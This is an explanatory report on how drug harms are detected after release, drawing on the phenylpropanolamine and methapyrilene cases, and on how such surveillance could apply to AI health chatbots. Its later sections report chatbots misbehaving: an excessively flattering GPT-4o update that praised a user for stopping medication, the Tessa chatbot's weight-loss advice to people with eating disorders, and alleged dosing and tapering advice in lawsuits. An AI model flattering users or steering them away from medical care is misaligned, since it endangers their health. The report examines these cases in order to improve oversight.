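Tests before release can't find every danger, because some harms are too rare or appear too slowly. Phenylpropanolamine, a decongestant and appetite suppressant, satisfied two of the FDA's expert panels, and Americans took it for decades before the agency concluded that it was causing strokes. Regulators therefore also need ways to notice and stop harm after a product goes on sale.

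### Who tells the FDA

Until 2007, companies that sold OTC drugs under a monograph had no duty to tell the FDA when a drug hurt a customer. Congress created one in a December 2006 law that took effect a year later. When the company named on the label receives a report of a serious adverse event, it must send the report and a copy of the label to the FDA within 15 business days.

An event is serious if it involves death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if the patient needed treatment to prevent one of these. Overdoses count, even deliberate ones. The company must also forward any new medical information it gets during the following year. It must keep records of every report, including those of minor events, for six years, and FDA inspectors can ask to see them.

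A company's duty to report adverse events covers only the reports that reach it. Someone has to suspect the drug and contact the company using the address or phone number on the label. Patients and doctors can also report directly to the FDA. In March 2026 the agency started merging its separate databases of reports into one, and it planned to add reports on medical devices in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the duty to report hasn't changed, so the merger makes reports easier to search but doesn't bring in more of them.

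Poison centres are a separate source of safety data. The United States has about 55, which take calls about roughly two million exposures a year and pool their records almost immediately. People call because they need help, so the centres learn of many poisonings that nobody would have reported to a manufacturer. Staff often phone back to ask how the patient is. The centres detect sudden poisonings much better than slow ones, because a person whose bromide level rises over three months has no obvious moment to call.

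### Why reports don't give a rate

The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that nobody can use adverse event reports to estimate how often an event happens. The FDA accepts reports without proof that the drug caused the event, and many contain too little detail to judge whether it did. Publicity brings in more reports even if the drug has not become more dangerous. The FDA adds that a customer and a company sometimes report the same event separately. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug without trouble.

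In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94% of harmful drug reactions had gone unreported. A drug's role is especially easy to miss when the reaction is a common illness. A doctor who treats a stroke is likely to think of blood pressure and smoking before asking about a cold remedy.

Phenylpropanolamine gives some idea of how much harm goes unreported. FDA's *Phenylpropanolamine-Containing Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use; Tentative Final Monographs* (2005) found 22 reports of bleeding strokes between 1991 and 2000, 16 of them in people aged 18 to 49. The agency also estimated that the drug caused 200 to 500 such strokes a year in that age group. Over nine years that would be 1,800 to 4,500 strokes, with fewer than 1 in 100 reported. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if it were ten times too high, the reports would have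 missed most cases.

All 22 reports concerned extended-release products. The FDA thought the lack of reports about ordinary tablets was more likely due to the reporting rules than to the tablets being safe, because companies selling them under the monograph system didn't have to report anything.

### Phenylpropanolamine under suspicion

In 1969, doctors began describing strokes in people who had taken phenylpropanolamine, and they eventually published more than 30 cases. Many of the patients were young women who had taken it, often for the first time, to lose weight. The drug can raise blood pressure, which made a causal link plausible. But young women also have strokes for other reasons, and the drug was so popular that some of them would have taken it the day before by coincidence.

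The two expert panels recommended the drug anyway, as a decongestant in 1976 and for weight control in 1982. FDA says it withheld final acceptance because of the stroke reports. The delay did not protect customers, because a drug could stay on sale while awaiting a decision. A 1984 study of patients in a health plan suggested that any risk was small.

In 1991 the FDA and the manufacturers agreed that a larger study was needed. The manufacturers paid for it and chose researchers at Yale, who recruited patients from December 1994 to July 1999. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the FDA said its decision on the drug would depend on the result, and that diet pills containing the drug could stay on the market until the FDA issued a final monograph. In 1996 the FDA proposed a new warning label.

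### The Yale study

Strokes are so rare in young adults that a trial would have needed an enormous number of people to detect a difference. The Yale team instead ran a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have the illness with that of similar people who don't.

The researchers found 702 patients aged 18 to 49 who had survived bleeding in or around the brain. For comparison, they dialled random phone numbers in the same areas to find 1,376 people who had not had a stroke and were of the same sex as the patients and similar in age, race and education. Interviewers asked both groups which medicines they had taken, and participants had to show the package for each one or identify it in photographs. They knew the study was about strokes but not which drug it concerned. The main comparison covered the three days before the stroke, or a matching three days for the comparison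 group.

Twenty-seven patients and 33 of the comparison group had taken phenylpropanolamine in those three days. A simple odds ratio divides the odds of having taken the drug among the patients by the odds in the comparison group:

(27 ÷ 675) ÷ (33 ÷ 1,343) ≈ 1.6

A ratio of 1 would mean no association, and for a rare illness the ratio is close to the relative risk. After allowing for the matching and for differences such as smoking and high blood pressure, Kernan, Viscoli and colleagues (2000), in *Phenylpropanolamine and the risk of hemorrhagic stroke*, reported these results:

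| Use of phenylpropanolamine | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any product, men and women | 1.49 | 0.84 to 2.64 |
| Cough or cold remedy, men and women | 1.23 | 0.68 to 2.24 |
| First use of any product, women | 3.13 | 0.86 to 11.46 |
| Appetite suppressant, women | 16.58 | 1.51 to 182.21 |

Only the confidence interval for appetite suppressants excludes 1. That result depends on seven women, six of them patients and one from the comparison group, so the interval is very wide. The study is good evidence that the diet pills raised the risk, but it gives a very poor estimate of how much.

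The FDA used a one-sided test, which the researchers had specified in advance because they only wanted to know whether the drug increased the risk. On that test, the increase in risk with first use in women was also significant (p = 0.042), while the journal's two-sided test of the same data gave p = 0.08. Readers who saw only one of these results could get a different impression of the danger from cold remedies than readers who saw only the other.

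The researchers checked unusually carefully for other explanations. An early headache from a bleed might have led someone to take a cold remedy, which would make the remedy look like the cause. Leaving out 154 patients with possible early symptoms barely changed the results. The study also excluded 389 people who died within 30 days and 194 who couldn't communicate. The researchers had good reason to exclude them, since including them would have meant relying on relatives' memories, but the study therefore couldn't measure the drug's part in the deadliest strokes.

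### A request, followed five years later by a proposal

In October 2000, 13 of 14 FDA advisers agreed that phenylpropanolamine was associated with strokes. In November the FDA asked companies to stop selling any product that contained it, including cold remedies. In *Phenylpropanolamine and hemorrhagic stroke*, Fleming (2001) accepted that there was a risk but called the request excessive, because people had used the decongestants safely for years.

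The numbers for cold remedies partly support Fleming's objection. The FDA answered that a stroke can do permanent damage and that nobody could tell in advance who was at risk, so a warning label would not have helped. People with colds also had alternatives. The FDA now proposes to remove one of them, oral phenylephrine, because it doesn't work, but another, pseudoephedrine, does. The FDA was right to ask for the withdrawal, since relief from a blocked nose isn't worth even a small risk of a stroke when another drug works.

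The FDA could only ask because it has no general power to order a recall of ordinary drugs. It could have gone to court to seize products as misbranded or unapproved, or started withdrawing approval from individually approved products after offering their makers a hearing. For products under the monograph system, it had to write a rule, which it proposed in December 2005. By then it knew of no OTC product that still contained the drug. The proposal was apparently still unfinished in 2020, when Congress took drugs in that position off the market by statute.

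Nearly all of the removal was therefore voluntary. The FDA's records listed about 400 products from about 100 manufacturers, and one large company took an $80 million charge for returned and unsold stock. CBS News reported in 2000 that manufacturers planned to comply without conceding that the drug was harmful. FDA's *Phenylpropanolamine (PPA) Information Page* said in 2003 that companies were still reformulating, and advised shoppers to read the label. The FDA couldn't separate the effect of its request from that of publicity and the fear of lawsuits.

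The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Prescription for Peril* blames the manufacturers for a two-decade struggle to keep the drug on sale and accuses them of concealing the results in 1999. It also criticizes the FDA's first steps as timid. Leaving the drug on sale in 1991 was defensible, because the evidence consisted mostly of scattered cases. But the study then took nine years, and the FDA's estimate implies that the drug caused thousands of strokes in that time.

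### Methapyrilene

The recall of methapyrilene, an antihistamine in most OTC sleep aids and daytime sedatives in the 1970s, was much faster and did not require the FDA to finish a rule first. On May 1, 1979, according to Forbes, the FDA said that the National Cancer Institute had found the drug to be a potent cause of cancer in animals. On June 8, 38 days later, the manufacturers' association announced that its members were recalling every oral product containing it. Most members planned to replace these products promptly with new versions.

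Methapyrilene was an easier case than phenylpropanolamine because a laboratory could test it on animals without tracing anyone's medical history, and companies had other antihistamines to use. The 38 days count only from the cancer institute's finding. The scientist William Lijinsky had raised the suspicion at a Senate hearing in 1977, and the FDA had proposed ending the drug's use in 1978. The recall covered only stock in shops, so bottles that people had already bought stayed in their homes.

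AI health advice is closer to phenylpropanolamine because no animal test can show that an answer is dangerous, and most of the bad outcomes, such as a late trip to hospital, also happen to people who never asked a chatbot.

### The log and the patient

An AI company knows what its chatbot told a user but seldom learns what the user did next. A doctor sees the patient but not the conversation. The doctors in the Seattle bromide case had this problem. A useful incident report would have to bring both kinds of evidence together:

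| Part of the report | Who usually has it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The company | Repeating the question and finding other users who got the same answer |
| The user's messages and any connected records | The company and the user | Checking what the chatbot had to work with |
| The full answer | The company and the user | Finding the mistake, including anything that undercut a warning |
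| What the user did | The user | Separating advice that people followed from advice they ignored |
| The medical outcome | The doctor or hospital | Judging the harm and looking for other causes |

The company could give users a button that preserves a conversation and produces a case number. A patient who wanted to report harm would give the number to a doctor, who would add the diagnosis, and an independent body would match the diagnosis to the conversation. Neither the company nor the hospital would need to see all of the other's records.

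This arrangement would protect privacy fairly well but would miss people who had died, felt ashamed or never blamed the chatbot. A system that automatically matched conversations to hospital records would find far more cases. It would also create a database linking people's most sensitive questions to their illnesses, and some people would stop asking such questions. Removing names wouldn't fully protect privacy, since a rare disease and a home town can be enough to identify someone. Companies also have legal reasons for caution. In 2023 GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescriptions, paid $1.5 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertisers.

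The evidence can also disappear, because OpenAI normally erases a deleted conversation within 30 days. The man in Seattle took bromide for three months, so a conversation he deleted at the start could have been erased before he stopped. The drug law's six-year retention rule would be excessive for every health question, but reasonable for conversations that someone has reported.

Unlike a box of tablets, a chatbot can ask users the next day how they are. Most wouldn't answer, and the users in the worst condition couldn't, so the results would have the same gap as the Yale study. Still, a company that asked a random sample of users would learn something about outcomes. Companies can already use their logs to calculate how often certain conversations occur. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.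 Drug reports can't provide such rates, though the rates don't show what happened to users afterwards.

Researchers could also run a case-control study of chatbots. They might compare people who reached hospital late with a heart attack or stroke to people who came promptly, and ask both groups to show any conversation they had with a chatbot about their symptoms. Everyone in the study would need to have had symptoms before deciding whether to go. Otherwise chatbots would look dangerous simply because ill people consult them. Even then, people who ask a chatbot may already have been reluctant to go, so the researchers would have to read the conversations to see whether the advice encouraged the delay.

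### Who has to report an AI incident

American companies that make medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, usually within 30 days of learning of them. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. If an app that calculates insulin doses gave a dangerous dose, its maker would have to report it even if the patient had noticed the error in time. The OTC drug law does not require companies to report near misses like this.

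General chatbots mostly fall outside this system, because their providers don't offer them as medical devices. Apparently neither OpenAI nor the hospital nor the seller of the bromide had to report the Seattle poisoning. It became public because three doctors wrote about it.

Newer AI laws cover part of the gap. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law was written for catastrophes, such as a loss of control over a model, so one dangerous answer about medication wouldn't normally qualify. The EU's broader rule requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and these can include serious harm to one person's health. The company still has to find out about the harm, which is harder than reporting it.

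Volunteers and international bodies also collect cases. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, takes submissions from anyone, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both depend heavily on press coverage, so they are more likely to include a strange poisoning than an ordinary heart attack that someone slept through. They can reveal what can go wrong, but a rise in entries may only mean that journalists have become more interested.

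### Blocking an answer, reverting a model, withdrawing a product

AI companies can remove a product, or part of one, far faster than drug companies can. The smallest step is to block one kind of answer. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews were giving misleading health information. One summary listed normal ranges for liver tests without explaining that they vary with age and sex, so a seriously ill person might have thought their result was normal. Within about ten days, Google had stopped showing summaries for some of these searches. But the newspaper found that slightly different wording still produced them, much as removing one brand from sale can leave the same drug available under other names.

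If the fault affects all kinds of answers, the company can go back to an earlier model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, a few days after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Users had posted screenshots online, including one in which the model praised someone for giving up their medication. The results of the company's usual tests had been good before release, and although some testers had felt that something was off, it had no specific test for flattery. Reverting also removed the update's improvements, but it was the right decision because OpenAI could restore them later. However, OpenAI relied on users' screenshots to detect the fault, and nobody knows how many people acted on the model's praise.

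Withdrawing the whole product is the most complete remedy, but it can leave users with nothing. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down a chatbot called Tessa after it advised people to count calories and lose weight, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity was closing its human helpline the same week. Withdrawing ChatGPT would be a much larger loss because it also gives a great deal of good advice, and many users would move to another chatbot. Withdrawal therefore makes more sense for a specialised health product than for a general one.

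| Kind of removal | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a type of answer | The mistake is narrow and easy to recognise | Different wording can get round it |
| Reverting to an earlier model | An update caused faults on many subjects | Users lose the update's improvements |
| Withdrawing the product | The product is dangerous for the people it is meant for | Users lose the good advice as well |

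None of these steps corrects advice that people have already received. Someone who stopped taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice doesn't start again because the company later changed the model. The makers of methapyrilene had no list of their customers, but an AI company that still has the conversations can search them for a dangerous answer and send a correction to everyone who received it. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked AI companies to do something similar for users exposed to harmful flattery or delusional answers. Companies would need to send these corrections carefully, because a message about someone's medication could appear on a phone that other people can see.

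### Models that nobody can recall

These remedies all depend on the company running the model on its own computers. Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines, change it and pass on copies.

The developer of an open-weight model can stop distributing it and publish a better one, but can't delete or update copies that people have already downloaded. The study by Bean and colleagues included both GPT-4o and Llama 3. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can still ask it about chest pain. The developer receives no log when someone runs the model at home, so it also can't find out what went wrong or whom to warn.

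Open-weight models let people ask embarrassing questions in private, and researchers can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. A regulator could still act against a company that builds a health app on a faulty open model, since the company can switch to another one. But neither the regulator nor the developer can remove the copies people have already downloaded, so developers of open-weight models have a stronger reason to test for dangerous health advice before release.

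### Accepting more uncertainty at the start

The speed of removal is relevant to a question in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty about an AI device before release if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of monitoring that the paper considers:

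- repeating the benchmark tests at intervals, with pass marks set in advance
- having clinicians review samples of real questions and answers
- watching for declines in performance when the users, the data or the underlying model change.

The main argument for the trade is that a long review delays useful products and still can't cover every question or every later change to the model. Innolitics, which had asked the FDA for this trade, thinks it could be the most important idea in the paper. Its clients would benefit from earlier approval, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A company that can revert a model within days also needs less certainty before release than one that would have to recall a drug from thousands of shops.

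Critics question whether the monitoring would happen. Lenz writes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps, but that in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to require the monitoring. Existing quality rules call for new checks when a company changes a product's design, but an AI product's performance can drift without such a change. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates.

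Sampling is also weak at finding rare failures. Suppose a chatbot makes a forbidden suggestion in one of every 10,000 conversations about salt, and clinicians read 1,000 of these conversations a month, chosen at random. The chance that they find no failures in a year is:

(1 − 0.0001)¹²'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 30%

At a million such conversations a week, the AI would make about 5,200 forbidden suggestions in that year. An AI grader could check far more conversations, but it would need to detect the failure.

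A bigger weakness is that all three methods examine the product's performance without following patients to find out what they did. They would catch an answer that recommends bromide but could easily miss a technically correct answer that many people misunderstand.

The FDA made a similar trade with phenylpropanolamine when it left the drug on sale during the Yale study. The agreement had no deadline and no rule for stopping sales early if more reports came in. A better agreement for AI would set a date for the results and state in advance which findings would make the company block answers or revert the model. With those conditions, the trade seems reasonable for a function such as explaining lab results, where most mistakes do limited damage. It is much harder to justify for advice on chest pain, because the company would learn that the product was failing from cases in which people had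 stayed home with heart attacks.

### What lawsuits can find

Private lawsuits are currently the main way for evidence about what a chatbot said and evidence about what happened to the user to come together in public. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died after ChatGPT suggested a dose of Xanax, had access to his chat logs. Several more cases followed their suit in 2026:

- A Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence.
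- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington, says that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was later in hospital with mental health problems, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.
- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

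These are allegations, and the complaints give only the plaintiffs' side, but they are useful as warnings, much like the early stroke reports. Three of the four cases, including Nelson's, involve doses or changes to medication, so a regulator might look there first. Four cases among hundreds of millions of users can't show how common the problem is, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win.

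Unlike an incident database, a court can also force a company to hand over internal documents. But companies often settle before a trial. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability suit against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old to go ahead, but only for claims about the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. That distinction could help plaintiffs get around the ruling that protected the mushroom encyclopedia. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective.

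It will often be difficult to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Someone who delayed going to hospital has to show that he would have gone sooner without the chatbot, and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. Proof may be easier in the epilepsy case if the log contains a specific schedule and she followed it.

Lawsuits do influence companies. The FDA listed the wish to avoid them among the reasons manufacturers stopped using phenylpropanolamine. Chatbot users may sue after following a bad answer but hardly ever sue over a refusal to help, so lawsuits give chatbot companies another reason to avoid medical questions.

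The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from looking for harm, since whatever it finds may help a plaintiff. Under the 2006 drug law, a report to the FDA is not an admission that the drug caused the injury, which partly addresses this problem. A reporting rule for AI would need the same protection, and injured users could still sue.
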